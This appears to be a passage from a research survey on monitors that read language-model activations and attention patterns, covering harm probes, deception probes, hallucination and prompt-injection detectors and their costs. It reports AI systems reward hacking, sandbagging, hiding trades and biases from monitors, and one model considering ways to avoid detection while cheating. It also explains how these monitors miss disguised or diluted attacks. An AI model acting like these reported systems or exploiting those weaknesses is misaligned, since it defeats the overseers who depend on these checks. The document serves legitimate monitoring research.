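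Attention patterns can also show whether later reasoning returns to a plan. When a model proposes two methods and follows one, receiver heads might show which proposal later sentences keep attending to. This could be misleading, because a model may also attend to a proposal when rejecting it. In the hexadecimal problem, blocking attention to the sentence where doubt about the answer of 20 first appeared affected the much later sentence explaining why 20 was wrong.

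Activations can also provide evidence of planning earlier than attention patterns. In the pen example, a decoder might detect from activations that the next sentence will be about packs and prices before the model writes it. The attention score for that sentence isn't available until at least four sentences later, when the calculation is well under way. Identifying an anchor takes at least ten more tokens.

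A monitor could combine the two methods by using receiver heads to select a few positions and then decoding the activations there. This would help most if the model had stored a plan at those positions that it didn't write down. The attention pattern could show at most where such a plan is, and decoders like those of Pochinkov and colleagues so far recover the topic but few of the details.

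## Monitors that read activations

Google and Anthropic use probes to monitor models the public can talk to. These probes detect things like requests for help with a cyberattack and were not designed to detect planning. They still show what it takes to turn a signal in a model's activations into an alarm someone can act on, and how such alarms fail.

### From a probe to an alarm

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, built a monitor for conversations in which a model's answer could do serious harm, such as when it gives medical or investment advice. They monitored Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

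They first chose a layer by training simple probes at different depths and testing them on unseen examples. Accuracy rose until about the middle of the network and then slowly fell, and they chose layer 31 of 80.

To get labelled examples, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o write high-stakes and low-stakes texts and rate them, then discarded those with ambiguous ratings. They also removed texts that a simple word-counting classifier could label from words like "minor" or "trivial", because a probe might otherwise learn to detect those words instead of the stakes.

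The third step is to fit the probe's weights. The simplest design is the logistic-regression probe described earlier, with its score w·xₜ averaged over all n tokens (xₜ is the residual stream at token t):

p = σ(b + (1/n) Σₜ w·xₜ)

Training adjusts w and the constant b to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which is −log p for a high-stakes text and −log(1 − p) for a low-stakes one. For a high-stakes text, a probability p of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, while a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30.

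Besides averaging the token scores, McKenzie and colleagues tried taking the highest score, the last token's score, and the highest average over any 40 consecutive tokens. Using only the last token consistently worked poorly, probably because the stakes of a conversation often depend on all of it.

The last step is to set a threshold, usually by scoring harmless traffic. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, set the thresholds of several Anthropic classifiers so that each would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. With 100,000 harmless conversations, the threshold would be just below the hundredth-highest score.

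*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) instead chose the threshold that minimised a weighted sum of errors. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. A false alarm on a legitimate question about computer security counts less than either, since Google can tolerate some of those.

### Attention probes do not read attention patterns

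Many of these monitors use a design called an attention probe. Despite its name, it reads activations. It replaces the plain average with a weighted one:

z = Σₜ αₜ (v·xₜ), where αₜ = exp(q·xₜ) / Σₛ exp(q·xₛ)

The formula resembles the one for an attention head, but q and v belong to the probe. Training fits both vectors to the labelled examples, and they then stay fixed for every text. The weights αₜ need not be related to the attention weights Aᵢⱼ that the model computes. For example, one of the model's heads might put a weight of 0.95 on a line break while the probe gives it almost none.

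The learned weights can change the result. In one prompt that McKenzie and colleagues examined, the word "jammer" had a high-stakes score, but the probe put most of its weight on "research" and "purposes" and classified the prompt as low-stakes. In an invented example, if "jammer" scores 4 and "research" scores −2, a plain average gives +1. If q·x is 0 for "jammer" and 2 for "research", the weights are 0.12 and 0.88, and the weighted average is −1.3.

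An attention probe also can't do what the model's own heads do, which is to compare two tokens. If an alarm requires z to exceed a threshold c, the condition can be rewritten as:

Σₜ exp(q·xₜ) (v·xₜ − c) > 0

Each token adds a term that depends only on its own residual stream. In the earlier example, where a query token and a key token each carry +1 or −1, no sum of these terms can separate matches from mismatches. A probe with one such set of weights could detect a match only after one of the model's heads had written the result into the residual stream.

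### What existing monitors detect

McKenzie and colleagues tested their probe on six sets of conversations unlike its training data, including medical notes and requests to use software tools. Its average AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen high-stakes text scores higher than a randomly chosen low-stakes one, was above 0.91 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Separate language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, prompted or fine-tuned for the task, did about as well. But with the threshold set to allow a 1% false-alarm rate, the probe caught only 43% of high-stakes texts, compared with 55% for the best language model.

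The Gemini probes detect prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. Kramár and colleagues chose this target partly because such prompts are hard to distinguish from legitimate security work and even ordinary programming. They developed the probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Google has since used the findings to deploy probes on public versions of Gemini. The probes in the study read the user's prompt before the model writes anything, so they detect what the user wants, not what the model is about to do.

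Anthropic's probe detects harmful exchanges about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It reads activations from all layers at once, and its performance fell steadily as Cunningham and colleagues used fewer layers. The probe has to produce a score at every token while the model is writing, but each training label covers a whole exchange, which may become harmful only near the end. If a harmful exchange and a harmless one open identically, standard training pushes the probe towards a 0.5 probability of harm throughout the opening, although nothing harmful has happened yet.

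Cunningham and colleagues solved this by averaging the score over 16 tokens and weighting each token's loss by the exponential of that average. A token with an average of 3 then counts about 148 times as much as one with an average of −2. Training therefore barely penalizes the probe for scoring the opening of a harmful exchange as harmless, but penalizes it heavily for a confident false alarm.

This suits a monitor that should stop harmful text as it appears, but a planning monitor needs nearly the opposite. It has to raise an alarm during the harmless opening, based on what the model has prepared but not yet written. Anthropic's training method barely rewards the probe for doing that.

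Other probes detect reward hacking, where a model gets a high score on a task by cheating. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking and probes that detect the signal. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in the result. A model can cheat without planning to, for example by copying an answer it comes across, so these probes don't detect planning either.

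Of the behaviors these monitors target, strategic deception comes closest to planning, because the model chooses its words for their later effect on someone's beliefs, which requires some look-ahead. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues trained linear probes to detect it. The scenarios include insider trading, where the model makes an illegal trade and may hide it from its managers, and sandbagging, where the model deliberately does badly on a test. McKenzie and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that probes can reliably detect deception across varied datasets. But a probe could succeed by detecting that a statement is false, or that the model has been told to lie, without detecting any look-ahead.

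### Rare cases and false alarms

A monitor with good test results can still produce mostly false alarms if the cases it looks for are rare. Suppose it catches 95% of true cases, raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless conversations, and one conversation in 10,000 is a true case. The table shows what happens in a million conversations.

| | True cases | Harmless conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 999,900 |
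| Alarms | 95 | 9,999 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are correct, or 0.94%. If r is the share of true cases, c the share of them that the monitor catches, and f its false-alarm rate, the general formula is:

share of alarms that are correct = rc / (rc + (1 − r)f)

Raising c from 0.95 to 1 barely helps, since it adds only five correct alarms. Lowering f helps much more. For half the alarms to be correct, the monitor could raise a false alarm on only about one in 10,500 harmless conversations.

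Tests often hide this problem because they contain similar numbers of both kinds of text. In the tests by McKenzie and colleagues, half the texts were high-stakes. At that ratio, if a probe catches 43% of true cases and wrongly flags 1% of other texts, about 98% of its alarms are correct. With one true case in 10,000, only 0.4% would be correct.

The usual remedy is a second monitor that checks the first one's alarms. If it had the same error rates as the monitor in the table and made its errors independently, it would pass on about 90 of the 95 correct alarms and only 100 of the 9,999 false ones, so 47% of the remaining alarms would be correct. Real monitors, however, tend to make some of the same mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe's scores agreed less closely with a separate language model's scores than two such models' scores agreed with each other. Combining a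 probe with a language model is therefore a reasonable choice.

Their final system works this way. In a trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, the probe sent 5.5% of exchanges to a second classifier, and the threshold on the combined score would have refused 0.05% of queries. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to get around the system and found one serious vulnerability, but no method that worked on all eight test questions.

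A safety monitor also has to identify what a plan is for, because nearly all planning is presumably harmless. A perfect planning detector would raise an alarm whenever a model prepared a rhyme or chose "an" because "accountant" was coming.

### Short training texts and long conversations

The largest failure in the Gemini study came from longer prompts. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short prompts, then tested them on prompts averaging over 900,000 tokens. These contained a short request at the start, middle or end of a large amount of computer code.

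Averaging fails here because harmless tokens dilute the scores of harmful ones. Suppose each of the 50 tokens in a harmful request scores 4, and each token of harmless code scores −1. The request alone averages 4. Adding 950 tokens of code lowers the average to −0.75, and adding 900,000 lowers it to almost exactly −1. Taking the highest score avoids this dilution, but then any one of the 900,000 code tokens could cause a false alarm.

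The table shows both problems. Each probe's threshold came from separate validation data that contained no long prompts.

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Sum of each head's highest token score (20 heads) | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
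| Attention probe, highest 10-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

The probe in the fifth row, which Kramár and colleagues chose for further experiments, calculates a weighted average within every run of ten tokens and takes the highest average. It works almost as well as the probe in the last row, although its training included no long prompts. Training on long prompts required 22 times the resources.

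Even with the ten-token window, the probe missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation and 42% of those that another model had rewritten to disguise the request. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14% and 21% when it classified the prompts itself. Combining the two gave a lower weighted error than either alone, though with wide margins of uncertainty. The combination relied on the probe when its score was very high or very low and used Flash for the uncertain 8% of prompts.

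Dilution would be an even bigger problem for a monitor that looks for plans. The features for "rabbit" in Claude 3.5 Haiku mattered at a single line break, and averaging the scores over the whole poem could easily hide them. Using the highest score would find them, but it would also flag every mention of a rabbit, even when the model wasn't planning to use the word.

### Topics mistaken for intentions

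A probe trained to detect harmful text may instead learn to detect text about weapons, because that is easier to learn. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. McKenzie and colleagues tested their probe on prompts they wrote by hand. It classified a question about leaving a building with a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but as low-stakes when they deleted "emergency".

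*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) describes the same weakness in other probes, which raised false alarms on conversations about video game strategy. It attributes the false alarms to the probes working mainly as keyword detectors. For the same reason, they also miss harmful text that doesn't contain the expected words.

Even a probe that ignored keywords might not have enough information to judge whether a request is legitimate. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) tests probes on pairs of requests that share a topic and similar wording but ask for different actions, one harmful and one harmless. It points out that legitimacy may also depend on who is asking and what they have permission to do. If a security researcher and a criminal send the same words, the model's activations at those words are identical, so no probe that reads only those activations can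 distinguish between the two requests.

This weakness doesn't affect every probe equally. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) trained deception probes on short true and false statements, such as ones about whales, and tested them on ten richer datasets. The researchers repeated the training with 11 other sets of facts to see whether the subject mattered. They concluded that the probes detect an intention to deceive rather than particular content. They also found that the best probe differs between types of deception, so they recommend choosing one for the type expected, which is difficult without knowing in advance how a model might deceive.

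Adding training examples from the setting where the monitor will run can help. McKenzie and colleagues noticeably improved their probe with as few as 32 such examples, and with enough of them it outperformed the best language model they had prompted. Collecting these examples is practical for medical conversations, which are common, but not for a kind of deception that nobody has yet observed.

Training can also make a model harder for probes to read. McKenzie and colleagues advise against relying on a single probe for critical decisions.

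### Labels for deception

To test a deception probe, researchers need examples known to be deceptive and others known to be honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that good enough examples don't yet exist. They define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone to accomplish something, so labeling an example means judging the model's beliefs and goals as well as its words.

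One problem is that a misleading answer may be a reflex. An opossum that plays dead misleads a predator without knowing what the predator believes. A poker player who bluffs expects the opponent to draw a false conclusion and fold, and would act differently against someone who never folds. Researchers can train a model to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice, but the model has probably only learned a response to the name. Smith and colleagues discuss a harder case, in which training rewarded a model for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants' cases more critically, and the monitor did not detect the bias. The model may have planned to hide its reason, or it may only have acquired a habit of writing critically about those applicants.

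The opossum differs from the poker player much as improvisation differs from planning in the rhyme studies, and the suggested test is similar. Smith and colleagues recommend changing the prompt to alter what the model believes about its audience, then checking whether its behaviour changes as it would if the model were following a strategy, which a single transcript can't show.

Roleplay causes a second problem. Models have usually been reluctant to deceive as ordinary assistants, so researchers put them into fictional scenarios that encourage deception. A model in such a scenario may intend to deceive someone, or it may be following an instruction to play a character, and a probe that detects roleplay might not detect intentional deception. Smith and colleagues include the scenarios of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues in this criticism.

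A prompt can also change what the model treats as true. If the model contradicts something it wrote in another context, researchers might label the new statement a lie even if it matches what the model now treats as true.

One response is to label false statements rather than intentions. *Telling FIBS* (2026) distinguishes falsehoods that can be checked against the text from those that depend on the model's beliefs. If an agent reports that all its tests passed when the log contains a failure, anyone can label the report false, whichever model wrote it. Such examples are much easier to collect in large numbers, but they don't establish whether the false report was part of a plan, because a careless model could write the same sentence.

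Planning is even harder to label. The rhyme probes had an objective label, the word that the model went on to write, but at the line break they mostly detected information that the models didn't use. To label a run as planned, researchers would have to intervene on it. Nobody has published a set of such labels large enough to train a monitor for longer plans.

### Turning activations into text

A probe can only score the property its labels describe. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' natural language autoencoders, which produced the descriptions of the planned "rabbit" in Claude Opus 4.6, need no labels. Training rewards a description only for how accurately a second model can rebuild the activation vector from it, so the descriptions may mention things nobody thought to look for.

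Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that these descriptions indicated Claude was aware of being tested in 26% of cases on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems. The figure was 16% in a test of whether Claude would do something destructive, such as deleting important files, although Claude never wrote that it suspected a test. In real conversations it was below 1%, which shows that the descriptions don't simply mention testing everywhere.

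The result closest to planning comes from Claude Mythos Preview, which cheated on a training task. Descriptions of its activations mentioned ways to avoid detection. To detect that intention, a probe would have needed labelled examples of it. But the descriptions alone don't show that these thoughts controlled what the model did next. Showing that would take an experiment like the one that replaced "rabbit" with "mouse".

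Anthropic also tested whether descriptions can reveal a goal that persists over many actions. Researchers had trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to have a hidden motivation that caused dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. An automated investigator with the descriptions identified the motivation in 12 to 15% of attempts without seeing the training data, compared with less than 3% with other interpretability tools. This is a large improvement, but the investigator still failed in most attempts, even though researchers had deliberately trained the motivation into the model.

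A false statement about the model's reasoning is harder to check than an invented detail like the white jacket, which can be compared with the text. The method also generates hundreds of tokens for each activation vector, so it is impractical to apply to every token of a long transcript.

A simpler tool, the Jacobian lens, applies a single linear map at each layer to read out the concepts the model represents there. Researchers derive the map from Jacobians averaged over many positions in many texts. These Jacobians measure how small changes in the activations affect what the model computes later. In preliminary work published in *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) improved the lens, mainly by grouping similar activations and discarding groups that gave poor readings. The new version more reliably shows the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. But like the planning features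 in Qwen-3, these readings don't separate plans from associations.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that monitoring activations has become more urgent because models can do more reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic found, for example, that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) cautions that many AI monitoring techniques are new and that researchers poorly understand how well they work and where they fail.

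## Monitors that read attention patterns

Researchers have built detectors from attention weights alone, mostly to catch factual errors and attacks on a model's instructions. In several cases they also ran activation probes on the same texts, which allows a more direct comparison of attention patterns and activations than most of the planning studies do.

### Looking back at the source

A model that summarises an article may invent a detail even though the article contains the right one. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, call this a contextual hallucination. They suspected that it is related to how much the model attends to the article and how much to its own new text. For every head and every new token, they compute a lookback ratio:

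ratio = C / (C + N)

C is the head's average attention weight on a token in the given context, and N is its average weight on a token the model has already written. Suppose a head puts 0.8 of its attention on a 400-token article and 0.2 on the 20 tokens written so far. Then C is 0.002, N is 0.01, and the ratio is only 0.17, even though most of the attention went to the article.

Meta's Llama 2 7B has 1,024 heads, so each token yields 1,024 ratios. Chuang and colleagues averaged each head's ratios over a stretch of text and trained a logistic regression to predict whether that text was hallucinated. GPT-4o labeled 1,000 news summaries and 2,655 answers to questions about documents. For comparison, Chuang and colleagues trained the same kind of classifier on activations from single layers. The table gives the AUROC of the classifiers trained on lookback ratios and on activations from layer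 28.

| Test | Attention, trained on answers | Activations, trained on answers | Attention, trained on summaries | Activations, trained on summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked spans, same task | 0.912 | 0.914 | 0.888 | 0.833 |
| Marked spans, other task | 0.853 | 0.836 | 0.820 | 0.847 |
| Eight-token windows, same task | 0.871 | 0.973 | 0.853 | 0.952 |
| Eight-token windows, other task | 0.661 | 0.577 | 0.660 | 0.588 |

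Neither attention detectors nor activation detectors were consistently better when spans were marked in advance. A working monitor has no marked spans and must score windows as the text appears. In that setting, activation detectors did far better than attention detectors on the task they were trained on and worse on the other task, though neither type transferred well.

Activations' lead on the same task may come partly from overlap between the training and test texts. *Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection* (Frasca, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2025) reused the annotated data but let no text appear in both sets. It also scored single tokens, which is harder. The best activation probe reached 0.730 on answers and 0.713 on summaries, while lookback ratios reached 0.719 and 0.744.

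The signal is also spread over many heads. When Chuang and colleagues trained a monitor on answers and tested it on marked spans in summaries, the ten most important heads gave an AUROC of 0.712, the top hundred gave 0.828, and all of them gave 0.853. In some heads, more attention to the model's own text was even associated with fewer hallucinations.

They then used the detector to choose among eight candidate continuations of eight tokens each. On a new set of news articles, this raised the share of correct summaries from 49.0% to 58.6%, whereas the activation classifiers didn't help. But they couldn't use the detector to choose between single tokens, because the attention pattern at a given step is the same whichever token the model writes next.

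### Attention drawn away from an instruction

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides an instruction in material the model processes, such as an email that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions. *Attention Tracker* (Hung, Ko and colleagues, 2024) found that during such attacks certain heads attend less from the last token of the prompt to the original instruction, and that the drop is larger in stronger attacks.

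To find these heads, they had GPT-4 write 30 random sentences and made a second version of each with a simple injected instruction. For each head, they measured the total weight on the original instruction, and kept the head if:

normal mean − 4 × normal standard deviation > attack mean + 4 × attack standard deviation

For example, a head that averages 0.80 on normal prompts and 0.30 on attacks, with a standard deviation of 0.05 on each, passes because four standard deviations below the first average (0.60) is still higher than four above the second (0.50). With standard deviations of 0.07, it would fail. In Llama 3 8B, about 0.3% of heads passed, or roughly three. The monitor averages the weight these heads put on the instruction and raises an alarm when the average falls below a threshold.

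Its AUROC was at least 0.97 in all five models tested, on two collections of short attacks. The choice of heads matters a great deal. On one collection, the AUROC for Llama 3 fell from 0.986 to 0.821 when every head was used, and to 0.869 when a stricter rule kept only 0.1% of heads.

Hung and colleagues concluded that the same heads work across datasets. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kawasaki and Lee, 2026) tested this on agents, which receive attacks inside long tool outputs. On one benchmark, AgentDojo, the average AUROC was 0.57, close to chance. Selecting heads on AgentDojo itself raised the average only to 0.62.

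The selection rule was part of the problem because it discards every head that attended more to the user's instruction during these attacks. In the smallest model, that was about 42% of heads. A classifier that gave every head its own positive or negative weight reached 0.94. These figures are rough because GPU memory limited the AgentDojo test to 51 cases.

Kawasaki and Lee also trained a logistic regression on activations. The table shows the average AUROC over four datasets, first when training and testing on the same dataset and then when testing on a different one.

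| Detector | Same dataset | Different dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Attention, every head weighted | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Activations | 0.94 | 0.58 |

As in the comparison with lookback ratios, the activation detector fits its own dataset best and transfers worst. Kawasaki and Lee suggest this is because it has more parameters to estimate and because attention weights contain less information about particular keywords. The difference in keyword information would also explain why activation monitors so often detect a topic instead of an intention. But Kawasaki and Lee's activation detector uses only the last token in the last layer, and McKenzie and colleagues got their best results near the middle of the network, so a better activation probe might narrow the gap.

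### The attention table as a graph

An attention pattern can also be treated as a graph, with tokens as nodes and attention weights as links. In *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps*, Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues (2025) suspected that factual errors coincide with bottlenecks in information flow. They looked for these bottlenecks in the eigenvalues of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix that describes how the nodes are connected.

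In a language model these eigenvalues are simple. Tokens can't attend to later tokens, so every entry above the diagonal is zero and the eigenvalues are the diagonal entries:

λᵢ = average weight that token i receives − weight that token i gives itself

The average covers the token itself and all later ones. A token that receives 0.30 on average and gives itself 0.10 has an eigenvalue of 0.20. The method sorts each head's eigenvalues, keeps up to 100 of the largest, and trains a logistic regression on the values kept from all heads. The "spectrum" is therefore a list of how much attention the most attended tokens receive. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that such features encode information about attention sinks.

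On trivia questions answered by Llama 3.1 8B, the eigenvalues reached an AUROC of 0.889, compared with 0.842 for an older measure based on how much each token attends to itself. But sorting the eigenvalues discards the tokens' positions, so a line break that stores a plan and a full stop that serves as an attention sink would look the same if they had the same eigenvalue.

Binkowski and colleagues compared their method mainly with other attention detectors. Frasca and colleagues added activation probes to the comparison, along with a more flexible detector, a graph neural network. This network updates its representation of each token using the tokens that token attends to. It can use attention weights alone or combine them with activations from one layer of the language model. The table shows the AUROC on five kinds of error.

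| Errors in | Best activation probe | Eigenvalues | Network, attention only | Network, attention and activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers based on a document | 0.730 | not tested | 0.748 | 0.722 |
| News summaries | 0.713 | not tested | 0.754 | 0.709 |
| Facts about films | 0.770 | 0.729 | 0.803 | 0.797 |
| Who a pronoun refers to | 0.766 | 0.741 | 0.704 | 0.778 |
| Arithmetic | 0.781 | 0.736 | 0.765 | 0.808 |

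The activation probe beat the eigenvalues on all three sets where both were tested. The network did best with attention alone on answers and summaries, where the mistake is a failure to use the given text. On arithmetic, the closest of the five sets to multi-step reasoning, the activation probe slightly beat the attention network, and the combination did best.

The network is also more powerful than a linear probe, so its better results don't show that attention weights contain more information. When Frasca and colleagues removed the links between tokens, the AUROC on summaries fell from 0.754 to 0.708. On arithmetic it fell only from 0.817 to 0.806 (they used a later layer's activations for this comparison). Much of the network's success on arithmetic therefore doesn't depend on which token attends to which.

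### Moving a detector to another model

Detectors that read attention should be easier to reuse on a new model than detectors that read activations, because an attention weight means the same thing in every transformer, while the meaning of a direction in activation space usually changes between models. However, a head's function is hard to predict from its position in the network.

Chuang and colleagues moved their detector from Llama 2 7B to the 13B version, which has 1,600 attention heads. They ran both models on the same texts and fitted a linear regression to estimate the smaller model's ratios from the larger model's. The detector then reached an AUROC of 0.806 on marked spans in answers, compared with 0.933 for a detector trained directly on the 13B model.

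This mapping has to be fitted again for every new model. Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid that in *LEMON*. They first compared Llama 2 7B with Mistral 7B, which has the same number of layers and heads. For one hallucinated token, the lookback ratios of heads in matching positions had a correlation of only 0.04. LEMON is a graph network whose output doesn't depend on the order of the heads within a layer. The researchers trained it on five models and tested it on a sixth, using each of the six as the test model in turn.

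The better version of LEMON averaged an AUROC of 0.694 for detecting hallucinations. Lookback ratios and an activation probe were both near chance, at 0.515 and 0.514. LEMON also uses the probability the model gave each token it wrote. Without those probabilities it reached 0.656, and the probabilities alone reached 0.598, so attention improves detection.

The activation probe had little chance of success, because the researchers only padded the activation vectors to a common length. There is no reason to expect the tenth number in one model's vector to represent the same thing as the tenth in another's. Aligning the activation spaces first, as others have done with linear maps, would have made the test fairer.

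### Recurring shapes

All these detectors start from a measure that someone chose in advance. In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) instead let a network learn which patterns recur. Their AP-MAE (attention-pattern masked autoencoder) treats each pattern as a 256-by-256-pixel greyscale image. It divides the image into patches, hides half of them, and learns to fill them in from the rest. The researchers first take the logarithm of the attention weights, because otherwise the few very large ones would dominate training.

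They trained it on 72 million patterns from StarCoder2, a family of code-writing models with 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters. Versions trained on one model could reconstruct patterns from the others with a somewhat larger error. The encodings fell into clusters that included diagonals, vertical stripes and square blocks. The blocks did not appear when the input was random tokens, so they may indicate meaningful computation.

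Katzy and colleagues trained a decision-tree classifier to predict whether StarCoder2 had completed a piece of Java code correctly, based on which cluster each head's attention pattern belonged to. Half the completions were correct, so guessing would be about 50% accurate. The classifier reached just over 70% at best, for end-of-line completions by the 15B model. For variable names and text strings it reached only 55 to 60%, similar to its accuracy on randomly chosen gaps. They did not include an activation probe for comparison.

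They also zeroed the output of the heads that mattered most to the classifier. On the end-of-line task, removing a small number of heads from the 15B model gave up to 271 more correct completions out of 2,000, which is the paper's headline gain of 13.6%. But the model originally got half of these 2,000 wrong, so the gain would probably be smaller on a task it usually gets right. Removing too many heads, often a few hundred, made every completion wrong. The classifier therefore found heads that influence the output, but its accuracy is far too low for it to serve as an alarm.

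AP-MAE could help find candidate heads for a planning monitor, since it groups patterns without labels. It would be less suited to the monitoring itself, because it tends to group patterns with the same overall shape even when their lines are in different places, and the exact position a head attends to is what matters in the couplet studies. Katzy and colleagues also limited their study to Java files cut to 256 tokens and trained AP-MAE only on patterns from correct completions.

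### What a planning monitor would need

None of these studies tested an attention monitor for planning. Attention Tracker is the closest precedent, because it uses selected heads, a known position and a baseline for comparison. A planning monitor would need all three, plus a causal check that the selected heads carry the plan.

The rhyme heads in Gemma3 27B are a natural place to start. Ma and Rui identified a planning site, the line break, and five heads that carry the rhyme there from the last word of the first line. A monitor could work as follows:

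1. At every line break, record the weight that each of the five heads puts on the last word before it.
2. Do the same for a baseline of prose, lists and unrhymed verse, and keep only the heads whose weights differ clearly between rhymed and unrhymed text.
3. Average the weights of the remaining heads and set a threshold that gives an acceptable rate of false alarms on the baseline.
4. For a sample of alarms, replace the outputs of these heads with those from a line that has a different rhyme, and check that the rhyme changes. Do the same for a sample of line breaks that raised no alarm.

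The second step might eliminate the heads with the strongest attention to the last word. Three of the five put 95% or more of their attention there, but Ma and Rui measured this on couplets. If a head has an average weight of 0.99 in couplets and 0.98 in prose, it may just attend to the previous word at every line break. A head that averages 0.50 in couplets and 0.10 in prose would be much more useful. If none of the five differs between couplets and prose, the monitor can't work, even if the heads are important to the rhyme.

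The fourth step is necessary because a model can store the rhyme at the line break without using it. This step uses activations, but the monitor wouldn't have to run it on every text.

Even if the monitor worked, it could not identify the planned word, the most useful part of the plan, because the five heads could have identical attention weights after "fright" and after "fear". It would need to read the heads' outputs to identify even the rhyme's sound.

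The monitor would also miss a rhyme that the model took directly from the last word. An alarm also wouldn't show that the model later used what it had stored. To detect that, the monitor would also need to read the heads that attend from the second line back to the line break. But if these heads behave like the two in Gemma2 9B, their attention weights wouldn't show when the rhyme was affecting the text.

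Researchers would have to repeat all this work for each model and each kind of plan. They don't know which heads are involved when a model plans to deceive someone, or where that planning happens. In reasoning models, they could use receiver heads to decide where to look, but only in hindsight.

A fair trial should also include a detector that reads only the text. A request for a couplet and a finished first line already make it clear that a rhyme is due, so the attention monitor would have to detect something that the text doesn't show. It could be tested on prompts that leave open whether the second line should rhyme, by checking if the attention weights at the line break predict whether the model rhymes.

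## What each kind of monitoring costs

Recording attention patterns can take hundreds of times more resources than recording activations if a monitor has to collect whole tables of attention weights. It can take slightly fewer if the relevant heads and positions are already known.

### Whole tables and single rows

For a text of n tokens, one layer's residual stream contains n × d numbers, where d is its width. If the layer has H attention heads, their patterns contain about H × n²/2 weights, since each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. Dividing the second number by the first gives:

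attention weights per activation = Hn / (2d)

In a model with 32 heads per layer and a width of 5,000, storing each number in two bytes, one layer's activations for a text of 100,000 tokens take 1 GB and its attention patterns take 320 GB. For 60 layers, the totals are 60 GB and about 19 TB. The ratio falls as the text gets shorter. Below about 310 tokens, the attention patterns are smaller than the activations, and for a couplet of 20 tokens they are about a sixteenth of the size.

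Software that keeps full tables usually stores the zeros for later tokens, which doubles the size of the tables. Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues (2026), in *FlashAttention with Statistics*, calculate that one layer with the dimensions of Qwen3-8B would need 64 GiB for a text of 32,000 tokens. All 36 layers would need 152 GiB, more than their GPU can hold, for a text of only 8,400 tokens.

Someone who saves the 1 GB of activations entering a layer doesn't need to store the 320 GB of tables, because they can recompute any part of the tables when an alarm makes it worth checking.

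Monitoring takes much less computation when the relevant heads and position are already known. The five heads that carry the rhyme in Gemma3 27B matter only at the line break, so a monitor needs just five rows of attention weights, one per head. The server already stores the keys of earlier tokens while the model writes, so the monitor can multiply each head's query at the line break by those keys. With 100,000 keys of 128 entries each, the five rows take 64 million multiplications. The model performs roughly 27 billion for every token it writes, so the monitor adds about 0.2% at each line break and nothing at other tokens.

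*Your Model Already Knows* (2026) uses this approach in a model that controls a robot. It saves the inputs to the attention modules and rebuilds the attention weights of one head in one layer, only for the tokens used to choose an action and the parts of the camera image. This adds one small matrix multiplication and a softmax, which is negligible compared with the full run.

### Why fast attention code discards the weights

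A GPU has a small amount of very fast memory beside its processors and much more slow memory. Older attention code writes every score to the slow memory and reads it back to apply the softmax. FlashAttention, the standard method in modern serving software, processes the keys in blocks small enough for the fast memory. For each query, it keeps the highest score so far, a running sum of exponentials and a running weighted sum of value vectors. It then discards the block's scores and loads the next block.

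Suppose three keys have scores of 1, 3 and 4, and the first two are in the first block. The key with a score of 3 has a weight of 0.88 after the first block but only 0.26 after the second. A key's final weight therefore depends on every later block, but the code has discarded the earlier scores by the time it reaches the last one.

The code does save one number for each query, the logarithm of the full sum of exponentials, which is 4.35 in this example. With that number, Lᵢ, one can recover any single weight by recomputing one score:

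Aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ − Lᵢ)

For the score of 3, this gives exp(3 − 4.35), or 0.26. If the rhyme monitor needs only the weight on the last word, it can compute one dot product per head, or 640 multiplications for all five heads. A linear probe at the same line break takes 5,376 multiplications, one for each entry in Gemma3 27B's residual stream. So reading attention can take less computation than reading activations, although both amounts are trivial.

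Other attention measures take more work. Volodichev and colleagues group them by what the code has to do:

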